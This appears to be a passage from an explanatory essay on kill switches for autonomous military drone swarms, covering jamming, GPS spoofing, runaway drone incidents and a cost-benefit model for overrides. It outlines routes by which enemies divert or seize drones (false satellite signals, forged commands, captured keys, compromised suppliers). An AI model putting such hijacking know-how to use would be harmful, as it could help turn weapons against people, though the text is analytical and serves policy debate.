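# Kill switches for autonomous drone swarms: stopping one's own drones when they fail, are captured or are turned around

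## What a drone swarm is and what stopping it can mean

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, and a drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange data in flight and adjust to one another, under one or a few operators. The operator is the person or unit that launches the swarm, gives it its task and has the right to stop it. Armed forces want swarms largely to reduce the number of people their drones need. Unless it follows a pre-programmed path, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 reprint from *The Economist*. In a swarm, one person could direct many drones. That person is then responsible for aircraft that nobody steers individually, and needs a way to stop them. A kill switch, or override, is the whole system that lets an authorised person stop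 the drones whatever their own software is doing. The message that triggers it is the stop command.

### The loop that holds a swarm together

Some swarms depend on one central computer, and the whole group is lost if that computer fails. In a distributed swarm, each drone does its own computing in a loop that repeats throughout the flight. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) divides the loop into four steps. The drone first reads its sensors to find its own position and speed. It then exchanges this information with the other drones. Next, its software computes the differences, such as the distance to each neighbour and their relative speed. Finally, the drone uses those differences and its goals to work out its next movement.

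Three goals compete in the last step. The drone should move towards its destination, keep clear of obstacles and neighbours, and stay with the group. The software turns each goal into a small velocity of its own and adds them up, in outline like this:

v = a · v(destination) + b · v(avoidance) + c · v(formation)

The designer tunes the weights a, b and c. When an obstacle is ahead, the first two terms have to outweigh the third, or the pull of the formation can steer the drone into the obstacle.

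No step of this loop needs a human, though people set its goals. A stop command must either change those goals, so that the loop itself brings the drone down, or cut the loop off from the motors.

Many so-called swarms have no such loop. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an essay on a Ukrainian military news site, reserves the word for groups that share information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour together. A hundred drones on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo. Most Russian raids with Shahed attack drones are salvoes too, since no public evidence shows the drones dividing up targets in flight. The 117 small drones that Ukraine sent against Russian air bases in June 2025 did not act as a group either; their coordination came from eighteen months of planning. The boundary is not sharp, though. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has for two decades had a simple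 rule for salvoes, in which the first missile takes the most important target and the second takes the next. The Straits Times counts that as the lowest level of swarming.

The other extreme is a drone with its own pilot, who can stop it by flying it somewhere else. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system between a piloted drone and a swarm, which already delivers cargo at the front. One operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that do not cross, and the drones fly there by themselves without satellite navigation. The operator switches from one drone to the next and flies each by hand only for the last minutes.

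Task sharing makes a swarm harder to stop. Nemyx, a swarming program from the American company Auterion, automatically reassigns a lost drone's target to another drone. If a stop command reaches only eight of ten drones, the other two may therefore take over their targets and continue the attack.

### What is in use in 2026

The figures in circulation run from three drones to more than 33,000, and the large ones mostly describe something other than a combat swarm.

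Swarms used in combat usually have three drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes groups that Ukraine flies with software from the company Swarmer, in which one drone scouts and two carry bombs. The operator sets the zone, orders the strikes and can abort, while the drones decide among themselves which one attacks and when. Swarmer has tested up to 25 drones together, was preparing a test of 100 and designed the software for as many as 690. The same article calls swarms a battlefield staple, and one Ukrainian officer says that his unit has used the system more than 100 times. Militarnyi, however, reported in August 2026 that combat use remains tactical, with three, eight or at most 25 drones, and that neither side has autonomous swarms at scale. Both accounts can be true if small swarms are used often. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms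 of tens of drones only in two or three years, mainly because the radio networks through which the drones share data are hard to enlarge.

Other armies are mostly still running trials. Britain has tested eight drones that an operator commands as one group, and plans more experiments in 2026 and 2027, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed a system named Atlas, with a command vehicle that can supposedly manage 96 drones, but SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that nobody has independently verified any of this. The research institute of the state-owned group behind Atlas argued in September that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive but be useless in battle, as Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*.

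The newest large figure comes from December 2026, when the American firm Swarm Defense Technologies showed 1,000 drones under a single operator as a future shield against air attack. According to OBOZ.UA's *В США показали концепцію воздушного щита из 1000 дронов*, the drones can so far take off, fly in formation without colliding, and land, but they cannot intercept anything. Light shows use even more drones. Udinmwen (2026), in *China's latest drone spectacle transformed the night sky*, reports 33,615 in one Chinese display.

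How much a drone decides for itself does not depend on how many fly together. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, writing in Salon, describes a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 that killed three civilians. People chose the station as the target area, and the drone's software picked the exact aim point. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, using a map that a human had drawn. Ukraine says it has also used a drone that chooses targets without a radio link to a pilot, though it has not mass-produced it. McAuliffe finds no reliable count of drones with AI functions, but reports suggest that they make up a small share of the millions in the war. She treats swarms that choose their own targets as the next step.

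### Three links, and what an enemy can do to them

A drone in a swarm may depend on three links: the radio link to its operator, the satellite signals it uses to find its position, and communication with the other drones. An enemy can jam a link by drowning the signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it, or spoof it by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real.

Jamming the operator's radio puts the drone into what engineers call lost link, in which it no longer receives its operator's signals. No stop command can reach it over that link, and what it does next depends on its design. It may well carry on with its mission. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator because of interference, but its own guidance completed the attack and it hit what was probably a Russian tank. Spoofing the link means sending the drone forged orders. If the drone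 cannot tell them from real ones, the enemy can redirect or stop it.

Jamming satellite navigation signals leaves a drone unable to determine its position from them. Yao and colleagues mention a show in Hong Kong in which 46 drones crashed for this reason. Spoofing is harder to notice because the drone still calculates a position, but the wrong one. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they come from, so a stronger false signal can replace the true one. Ukraine has used spoofing to send Russian attack drones off course.

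Drones can exchange information without radio. Russia's V2U attack drones, for example, have wings of different colours and follow one another by sight. When drones do use radio, jamming deprives each one of its neighbours' positions, so the second step of the loop runs on old data or none. This does not necessarily break up the group at once. Lockheed Martin says a defensive formation it demonstrated kept working while some drones had briefly lost their connection, though this is the company's account of its own demonstration. An attacker can also spoof the exchange by sending messages in the name of a member, but checks on the sender's identity can keep these out. Those checks do not help when a genuine member passes on a false satellite position. Its neighbours then adjust to the wrong position.

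Engineers counter jamming by making drones depend less on the links. Swarmer's operator, for instance, can transmit to the swarm only once a minute. This protects the link from the enemy but can delay an order to stop by up to a minute, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres.

### What "stop" can mean

Stopping an aircraft is less simple than stopping a car. An aircraft cannot pull over to the side of the road, as Mejias and Roberts (2026) put it in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, so somebody has to design a safe response to failure in advance. For an armed drone, "stopping" can refer to at least six different results.

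| Kind of stop | What the drone does | What the stop leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to fire | Flies on without attacking | An armed drone is still in the air |
| Make the warhead safe | Blocks the fuze | The drone can still hit something, with explosive on board |
| Return | Flies back to where it started | It needs a position, a charged battery and a clear path |
| Land | Comes down where it is | Below may be water, a crowd or the enemy |
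| Fall | Shuts off its motors | It hits whatever is underneath |
| Become unusable | Erases its keys and software, or destroys its electronics | It protects secrets after capture and does little about a drone in flight |

Returning and landing are soft kills, which end the mission but leave the drone able to land under control. A hard kill cuts power or control, and the drone falls. The remaining entries concern the weapon and the secrets on board, and an operator might want to combine them with either kind of kill.

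These results can conflict, as they did at a light show in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the show almost second by second in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). Each of the 500 drones flew a preset path, so they were not strictly a swarm, but the pilot had much the same options for stopping them as a military operator would. Shortly after launch, the wind rose above the drones' published limit, and over the harbour it reached more than twice that limit. Drones drifted out of position and collided.

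The pilot could order the drones to hold still, return, land or shut off their motors. Ordering the whole fleet to return would probably have caused more collisions, because the drones had no sensors for avoiding one another. Landing where they were would have put them in the harbour, and they could not float. Shutting off the motors would have had the same result faster. Holding still kept them in a wind they could not withstand. The pilot chose to hold the fleet and bring back the drones in the most trouble one at a time, while the copilot used the kill switch on a single drone that had flown away. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the water.

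The pilot did not necessarily choose badly once the trouble had begun. Over an empty field, "land" would have been the obvious order and would have worked as a soft kill, but over water the same order results in a total loss. An override with a single fixed response will therefore be wrong in some places.

### Failed stops, false stops and the reasons for stopping

An override can go wrong in two ways. The first is a failed stop, in which the override does not work when the operator needs it. In Melbourne, the pilot's first order to hold had no effect because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive it. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected. Within about a minute the control station lost its connection to almost 400 of them, and no later order from it could have reached those drones.

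In a false stop, the override triggers when it should not, because of a fault or an enemy's act. A drone show in Sydney on 25 May 2026 came close to one. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* reports that the operator, SkyMagic, blamed a change in the radio environment after take-off for degrading the drones' positioning and setting off automatic failsafe landings. According to a company statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the pilots gave a stop command only afterwards, which held the fleet still in the air, and then sent the unaffected drones home. The show lost 89 of roughly 1,000 drones, and a witness heard some of them smash onto the wharf.

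SkyMagic said it suspected no foul play, but the explanation so far comes only from the company. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation that it expected to finish in the last quarter of the year. If SkyMagic is right, radio interference alone brought down part of a fleet that nobody had ordered to stop, and an enemy could cause such interference on purpose. The failsafe arguably did its job, since a drone that does not know where it is should probably come down. But if designers make drones quicker to stop when in doubt, fewer will fail to stop when they should and more will stop when they shouldn't.

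How much of each risk to accept depends on why the operator wants to stop the swarm. The simplest reason is malfunction, which includes failure in conditions the drones cannot handle, such as the wind in Melbourne. In a swarm, a malfunction can spread. For example, a V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead may attack out of turn and lead its followers to do the same. Still, a broken sensor or a gust of wind is not a deliberate attempt to defeat the stop command.

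An enemy who has diverted a drone, or captured one with its keys inside, has good reason to block the operator's stop command and may try to use the override against the rest of the swarm. The designer therefore has to assume that the enemy knows about the override and is looking for a way into it.

The last reason to stop a drone is that its software may pursue its task against the operator's wishes, even when nothing is broken and no enemy is involved. Swarmer's bombers keep attacking until they recognise that the target has been destroyed. They might fail to recognise this, or civilians might arrive during the attack. The operator can order them to abort, but the order will not stop them if it has to pass through the software running the attack and that software ignores it or gives the task priority. The override then has to work without relying on the drone's own program.

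## The case for requiring an override, and the case against

The first argument for requiring an override is that crews can lose control of their drones. The US armed forces have lost several drones this way.

### Runaway machines

On 13 September 2009, an American crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on towards the border with Tajikistan. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, the Air Force ordered the shot only after exhausting every option for regaining control. An F-15E fighter then hit the Reaper with a Sidewinder missile. In its first statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the U.S. Air Force said that a manned aircraft had brought the drone down in a remote area and that it had no reports of civilian injuries. But according to later leaked documents, summarised in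 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, the missile destroyed the engine, and the controller regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into a mountainside.

The US Navy had a milder scare on 2 August 2010 with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that weighs up to 3,150 pounds (1.4 tonnes). About 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland, the ground crew lost contact. Its software should then have flown it back to base, but it veered north-west instead, according to FlightGlobal. It flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles from the city. The crew regained control by switching to another ground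 station, which took about half an hour according to a New York Times report cited by IEEE Spectrum. The Navy blamed a software fault, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that something the operators did contributed to it.

The longest of these flights began at Fort Huachuca in Arizona on 31 January 2017. Soldiers launched a Shadow, a 450-pound surveillance drone that costs $1.5 million, and lost the link almost at once. They searched, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably broken up nearby. Nine days later a hiker found it in a tree outside Denver, with a wing missing. It had flown about 630 miles, although its radio link had a range of only 77 miles, according to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US armed forces. (The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) gives 623 miles.) Paul Scharre,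 a former Pentagon official for unmanned systems, suggested to Stars and Stripes that the automatic return had failed and the drone had kept its last heading. He contrasted it with a soldier, who would not wander into Colorado after getting lost on the same base. A constant heading cannot fully explain the flight, because radar showed the drone turning sharply north in New Mexico.

Nobody reported any injuries from the three flights. The flights only partly support the case for a kill switch, because the crew had lost the link in all three, and a stop command sent over that link would not have arrived either. The Fire Scout and the Shadow also had a kind of automatic soft kill on board, the programmed return, and it did not bring them home. These cases therefore support an override that has its own path to the drone or that acts without any signal. A Predator drone lost its link in September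 2017 and never regained it, and U.S. Air Force investigators could not establish why the crew had been unable to restore the link or where the wreckage was.

In 2009 the Air Force sent a fighter after a Reaper. That solution is not much use for a swarm, because commanders can hardly send a fighter after each of 25 small drones.

In an older case, a torpedo with neither radio nor software hit the submarine that fired it. On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired the 24th and last torpedo of her patrol off Formosa. The crew had checked it carefully. It curved left, broke the surface and circled back. The crew called for emergency speed and threw the rudder over, but according to the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)*, this only moved the hit from the middle of the ship to the stern. USSVI, an association of submarine veterans, says the torpedo hit about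 20 seconds after firing and that 78 men died. Nine survived, as prisoners of war.

Twenty-two of the other 23 torpedoes had hit enemy ships, so the weapon usually worked. Even if the torpedo had been able to receive a stop command, one would probably not have saved the Tang, because 20 seconds leaves a person very little time to notice, decide and act. A device inside the torpedo that shut it down after too wide a turn might have saved the submarine. Similarly, a person would probably have too little time to stop a drone launched close to its own troops, but a device on board might stop it.

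### Weapons that change hands

In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published by Scientific American, Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, argued that makers of weapons such as tanks and helicopters should consider building in a way to disable them remotely. His example was the Iraqi city of Mosul, which the insurgent group ISIS captured in June 2014 along with three army divisions' worth of American equipment, including helicopters, anti-aircraft guns and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS paraded the weapons, then used them to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish defenders. The United States responded by bombing its own former equipment and sending more arms to the Kurds. Zittrain noted that Apple had built remote disabling into the iPhone and that thefts had plummeted. He asked why a tank that can be turned against its rightful owners should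 not have the same protection as a phone.

When Schneier (2014), in *Kill Switches for Weapons*, drew attention to the proposal on a security blog, several readers objected that anyone who has a weapon for long enough can remove the switch. Others wrote that armies already have a policy of blowing up equipment they are about to lose. But the Iraqi army left its equipment behind when it fled Mosul. Zittrain largely agreed with the first objection. He told Popular Science, for *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, that no safeguard is foolproof and that hackers often regard physical possession as "game over". But he thought the useful measure was how much time and effort a thief needs to break the lock, since one that holds for a few months may be enough to get through a campaign.

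This argument suits drones better than tanks. One of Schneier's readers objected that a kill switch makes sense only in weapons that depend heavily on software, since otherwise a thief would just bypass it. A swarm does depend heavily on software, and its drones already contain the radios and computers that a lock would need. The lock would keep an enemy from using captured drones as a swarm, but he could still reuse their motors and explosive with a cheap controller.

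However, a lock against theft differs from a switch that stops a drone in flight. The lock has to work on a drone that has been lying in a captured depot with its battery out, perhaps for months, but it doesn't have to work quickly. Zittrain preferred a weapon that expires unless its owner renews it. An army could have a good lock of this kind and still have no quick way to stop a swarm that is attacking the wrong village.

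### The same flaw in every drone

Scharre's own argument, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016), concerns what happens when many machines share one program. He compares weapons by their damage potential, which is the amount of damage a weapon can do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, number of shots, speed and range, and above all on how long it takes somebody to intervene.

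Two anti-radar weapons illustrate this. HARM is an American missile that a crew fires at a particular radar and that flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy is a drone that searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar when it finds one. Suppose the same targeting fault makes both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. HARM can make the mistake only if a friendly radar is in its narrow field of view during those few minutes. Harpy has over thirty times as long to find one, and its crew may not be able to recall it. Still, each Harpy destroys at most one wrong target, while a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

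Scharre also argues that an army has to consider the damage its weapons could do if all those of one type failed together, because a software flaw in one is probably present in the others. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. A shared flaw endangered eight F-22 fighters on the type's first deployment to the Pacific, when all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

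Better testing helps, but it would still leave many errors. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code as the industry average, and of 0.1 to 0.5 in some rigorously tested programs. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the better rate would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones would not be.

Scharre worries most about mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side because of a fault, a hack or a situation that nobody foresaw. He had no example of it, and wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, so his argument rests on reasoning about software and on accidents elsewhere. The argument fits swarms well, since a swarm consists of many copies of one program that also react to one another. A weapon that ignores its orders could also cause trouble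 without firing, because soldiers would have to keep out of its way, as they would with a minefield. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog.

Scharre's first remedy is to have a person approve each attack, so that they can withhold approval after the first mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* also cites the risk of very fast fratricide as a reason for armies to keep people involved in decisions. But a swarm's operator may not approve every attack, which leaves the override as the operator's way to stop the drones after a mistake. The override limits the damage only if it works quickly, and it may not when the operator can transmit only once a minute, as with Swarmer's system.

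### What speaks against it

An override can also bring down the whole swarm, and the US Air Force has lost an aircraft to one. On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone worth $45 million, was on a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California when it rolled onto its back at 400 miles an hour and dived into the desert. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft, which, according to Time, had received a stop command and responded by shutting down its engine, erasing its classified data and setting its flaps for a spiral to the ground. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) attributes the command to a test range not involved in the flight. A team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada was testing its transmitter for flights planned for the following month. The Global Hawk was more than 250 kilometres away, as the aviation reporter Guy Norris wrote, but was flying high enough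 to receive the signal.

Each range checked for radio conflicts only within its own training area, which was normally enough for aircraft that flew lower. According to Flight International, the Air Force then changed the stop procedure to prevent a repeat. That is a fair response to an accident between two teams on the same side, but it does not settle what happens when an enemy tries to send the signal.

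Zittrain worried more about an adversary triggering the switch than about the switch failing to work. He told Johnson and Alluri (2015), in *Should weapons have a kill switch?*, that the last thing anyone wants is for an adversary to trigger it in a weapon that has not been stolen. Some of Schneier's readers went further and argued that the risk of a hack outweighs the risk of capture.

That objection seems right for a rifle, which has no radio, because adding one would give an enemy a way in. A drone that takes orders by radio already has that weakness, and an enemy who can forge its orders can do worse than stop it, so an override adds less risk than the critics suggest. It still adds some, because it bypasses the drone's own software, which therefore cannot refuse a forged stop command. Bypassing the software is also what makes the override useful against a malfunction, so the override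 needs better protection than the ordinary radio link. Scharre's point about identical copies also applies, since whoever finds a way to trigger the override in one drone has probably found it for all of them.

Another objection is that safety mechanisms can act at a bad moment, as in a Reaper accident at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which the U.S. Air Force dates to 22 August 2023. The drone had just touched down, and its pilot had set the throttle to idle. Three seconds later, the drone lost the pilot's signal. Its lost-link program applied full power to take off again, as it was designed to do at that speed. Six seconds after the drone left the runway, the signal returned, and the drone automatically gave control back to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle. Each step makes sense on its own, but the sequence caused the trouble, and testing each function separately would probably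 not have revealed it.

People can also be slow to see that something needs to be stopped. Scharre writes that in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators faced some 2,000 alarms and took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. The reactor had shut down automatically within seconds, but the core stayed hot and the accident continued. An operator watching dozens of drones on one screen may also struggle to tell which of them has gone wrong, or whether a strange manoeuvre is a fault at all.

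Soldiers have a similar complaint. One of Schneier's readers wrote that a built-in disabling device puts a weapon into a constant "maybe" state, which nobody wants in something their life depends on. Zittrain himself acknowledged that tanks start without a key because crews lose keys in battle, and that armies accept the risk of theft in return. If an override fails to stop the drones, the operator is no worse off than without one, unless they took a risk because they had it. A failed stop alone therefore does not undermine the case for an override.

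Zittrain's objection to his own proposal rests on that exception. If a government believes that it can switch off the weapons it gives away, it may give away more of them. He called this "a distinct possibility" when Popular Science asked whether the United States would arm more friendly groups. If the recipients then found an easy way around the switches, the world would be worse off. Similarly, a commander who trusts the override on his own army's swarm may send it over a town where he would not otherwise have risked it. Scharre gives a civilian example of such false comfort, calling the steering wheel in a self-driving car an "illusion of control" if the car is in dense motorway traffic and the driver is not paying attention.

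Zittrain had no real solution to this beyond careful execution, but he still thought the idea worth a serious look. A partial reply is that the problem comes from misplaced trust, which armies could reduce by measuring how often the override works under jamming, giving that figure to the commanders who rely on it, and not counting on the override to work more often than that.

### Putting numbers on it

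One of the calmer replies on Schneier's blog was that nobody can judge a kill switch in the abstract, because everything depends on the costs and benefits of a particular design. A simple inequality shows which costs and benefits matter. Let h be the chance that a mission needs a stop, r the chance that the override works when it is needed, and L the harm it then prevents. On the other side, f is the chance of a false stop, V the loss it causes, and c the cost of the override per mission, including its weight and upkeep. The override pays if

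h · r · L > f · V + c

The loss of one swarm is the unit of harm, so V = 1. Suppose that one mission in 1,000 needs a stop (h = 0.001), the override works nine times out of ten (r = 0.9), a runaway swarm would do 100 times as much harm as the loss of a swarm (L = 100), and the override costs nothing (c = 0). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real swarm. The left side is then 0.001 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.09, so the override is worth having if fewer than 9% of missions end in a false stop.

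That margin is generous for accidents, because a system that stopped by mistake on one flight in eleven would fail its first trials. But if an enemy can trigger the override in one mission in five, the army would do better without it. Over 1,000 missions, the override would prevent harm equivalent to losing 90 swarms on average, but cause the loss of 200.

The result is sensitive to every assumption, as these variations on the example show.

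| Change to the example | The override pays while false stops stay below |
|---|---|
| None | 9% of missions |
| The link is usually down when a stop is needed (r = 0.1) | 1% |
| Only one mission in 10,000 needs a stop (h = 0.0001) | 0.9% |
| The override costs a twentieth of a swarm per mission (c = 0.05) | 4% |
| A false stop costs ten swarms, because it leaves troops undefended (V = 10) | 0.9% |
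| A runaway would do ten times the harm (L = 1,000) | 90% |

Two of these deserve more attention than the rest. The first is r, the chance that the override works when it is needed, which can be far lower than its success rate on a test range. In the Reaper, Fire Scout and Shadow cases, the emergency was the loss of the link, so an override that used the same link would have had an r close to zero until the link returned.

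The other is V. A random fault strikes at an average moment, but an enemy who can choose will wait until the swarm is protecting something. He may also hold back until a single large battle, in which case f stays near zero for months and then jumps. An army that judges its override by the peacetime record would miss this. Designers can lower V by choosing a gentler stop. The stray signal from Nellis destroyed a Global Hawk because it triggered a hard kill. If it had sent the aircraft home, the Air Force would have lost only a day of testing. But a soft kill requires more from a drone that may already be malfunctioning, so it may also lower r.

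The same example can include the worry about extra missions. Without an override, the expected harm per mission is h · L, or 0.1. With an override that works nine times out of ten and causes false stops on 1% of missions, it is 0.02, of which 0.01 comes from failed stops and 0.01 from false ones. The army could then fly five times as many missions before the total expected harm returned to its old level. If the override works only half the time, the harm per mission is 0.06, and flying two thirds more missions cancels the benefit. These figures leave out whatever good the extra missions do, but they show that an army that overestimates r could add enough missions to cause more harm than it would have without an override.

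All this explains why an army might want an override. The reason to require one is that an army left to itself will choose too little protection, because it does not bear all of L. It feels the loss of its own drones to false stops immediately, while much of the harm from a runaway falls on civilians or on a neighbouring country, as it might have in Tajikistan. Zittrain made a similar point about landmines when he spoke to Johnson and Alluri. The army that lays a mine may not care that it will last for six years, since it doesn't expect the war to go on that long and somebody else has to dig it up.

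A rule that covers every drone would be hard to defend, though. For an unarmed scout, L might be about 1, which is the loss of the drones themselves. The left side of the inequality then falls to 0.0009, and the override is no longer worthwhile once it costs the equivalent of a thousandth of the swarm per mission, even if it never triggers by mistake. It would make more sense to tie the requirement to Scharre's damage potential, so that it applies to drones with heavy warheads, long range or many hours in the air. The rule would then have to count the swarm as one weapon, because fifty drones with small charges and the same software can together do far more damage than any one of them.

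## How an enemy diverts or takes over a drone

The ways an enemy can interfere with a drone differ greatly in how much control they give him. An article on the website Technology and Society sorts them by technique: attacks on the drone's built-in computers, malicious software, wireless hacking, false GPS signals and jamming. For an override, it is more useful to sort them into four routes by what the enemy gains, because that determines whether the owner's stop command still reaches the drone and has any effect.

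| Route | What the enemy needs | What he gains | Does a stop command still get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False navigation | A false satellite signal stronger than the real one | The drone obeys its owner but is wrong about where it is | Yes, if the drone has a working radio link |
| False commands | A way to send orders that the drone accepts as its operator's | Anything the operator could order | Perhaps, but the enemy may be able to cancel it |
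| Captured drone | A drone in fair condition, and time | Its software, its keys and the aircraft itself | Not to the captured drone, but normally to the others |
| Compromised control station or supplier | Access to the operator's computers, or to the drones' software before delivery | Possibly every drone at once | Not if it passes through anything the enemy controls |

Nearly all the public evidence from the war in Ukraine concerns false navigation.

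### A drone that is wrong about where it is

In July 2012 Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, showed a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives an animation of how false GPS signals divert a drone. In the animation, a drone flies towards a point set by its operator. When the false signals take hold, a second drone appears and moves away from the first, marking the position that the autopilot now calculates. The autopilot still follows the operator's order, but it brings the calculated position to the set point while the real aircraft goes somewhere else. Humphreys compared civilian GPS signals to Monopoly money because anyone can forge them. Military GPS signals are encrypted.

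His team had just shown that the method works. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, held at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own drone, a helicopter about five feet long of a type that police forces use. It hovered about 60 feet above the desert while the team sent false signals from a hilltop some 620 metres away. The signals made the helicopter's software calculate that it was rising. The autopilot responded by descending, until a safety pilot took manual control just before the helicopter would have hit the ground, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account by WNCG, the university's wireless research group.

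A second sensor did not prevent this. The helicopter took its height from an altimeter rather than GPS, but its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to estimate its position, and that was enough to make the estimate wrong.

The safety pilot's rescue of the helicopter shows that an override can work on a drone with false navigation. The false signals had not affected the pilot's control. However, the pilot was nearby and could presumably see the helicopter falling. An operator hundreds of kilometres away may see only the false position that the drone reports. The drone would then appear on course on the operator's map, with no sign that it needs stopping.

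An order to return relies on the same false position, so it may send the drone almost anywhere. An order to land or shut off the motors needs no position, but the operator will not know what is underneath the drone.

Iran had claimed a more ambitious success six months before the White Sands test. In December 2011 the CIA lost an RQ-170, a surveillance drone, over Iran, and it soon appeared on Iranian state television almost undamaged. An Iranian engineer said Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it head for home on autopilot, and then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using the encrypted military signals. Some experts suggested it might have fallen back on civilian signals after Iran jammed the military ones.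 WNCG noted in July 2012 that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how Iran got the drone intact. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), the incident underscored fears of spoofing but did not prove them justified.

Designers should take the engineer's story seriously even if it is untrue, because the method he described exploits a safety feature. Jamming triggers the drone's automatic return, which depends on satellite signals that an enemy may be able to fake.

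### Shaheds over Belarus

On the night of 1 December 2024, Russia launched 110 Shaheds and decoys at Ukraine. According to Vakulina, in *Lost and spoofed*, Ukraine shot down 52 and counted another 50 (45%) as "lost", meaning that they were not shot down but did not reach their targets. In an attack on 2 October, Ukraine had lost track of 23 drones out of 105 (22%). The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, attributed the increase to better Ukrainian electronic warfare. It concluded that Ukraine could now make Shaheds land or push them into Russian or Belarusian airspace, according to Litnarovych in *Ukraine Uses Electronic Warfare to Force Shahed Drones to Deviate*.

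The figures for lost drones are Ukraine's own. The category is broad and may include decoys that ran out of fuel. According to the Kyiv Post, some drones fall to the ground when they meet interference, and crews no longer have time to look for them all. Anglers and mushroom pickers often find them later.

The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent group that monitors the other side of the border, provides a better check. It counted nine Russian drones entering Belarus in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. A record 38 arrived on 24 and 25 November. Belarus scrambled jets, which the Institute for the Study of War took as a sign that Russia had neither expected the diversions nor warned its ally. The monitors believe that more drones crashed in Belarus than they know of, because the authorities suppress the news. A resident's camera filmed a crash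 on 3 October, and the authorities detained the owner of the house the next day.

Ukraine's president said that Russia launched more than 2,500 Shahed-type drones in November. The 151 that the monitors counted would be about 6% of these. If Ukraine's electronic warfare stopped close to 45% of the drones that month, most of those it stopped must have come down outside Belarus, probably in Ukraine.

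Mobile phones offer some independent evidence that Ukraine was sending false satellite signals as well as jamming real ones. During attacks, phones in Kyiv showed their location as Belarus, China or the Arctic Ocean. Jamming alone would normally have left them with no satellite position. Ukraine's General Staff publicly warned that its electronic warfare could disturb clocks and location services.

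The Kyiv Post also reports that one of Russia's Shahed drones turned around and hit a high-rise building in the Russian city of Belgorod, though it gives no date or source. As an explanation, the newspaper cites Oleh Katkov, an analyst at Defense Express Group, who said that a Shahed without a satellite signal follows its compass, which sometimes takes it north towards Belarus or Russia. If he is right, nobody in Ukraine aimed the drone at the building.

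### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

After Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, some of its drones strayed into Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from March 2026 onwards. One crashed into the chimney of an Estonian power plant, according to the Associated Press report *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (WTOP News, 2026). On 7 May another hit empty tanks at a Latvian oil depot and exploded. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister resigned, and the government fell. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. The next day an alert sent people in Vilnius into shelters and closed the city's airport, according to Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026).

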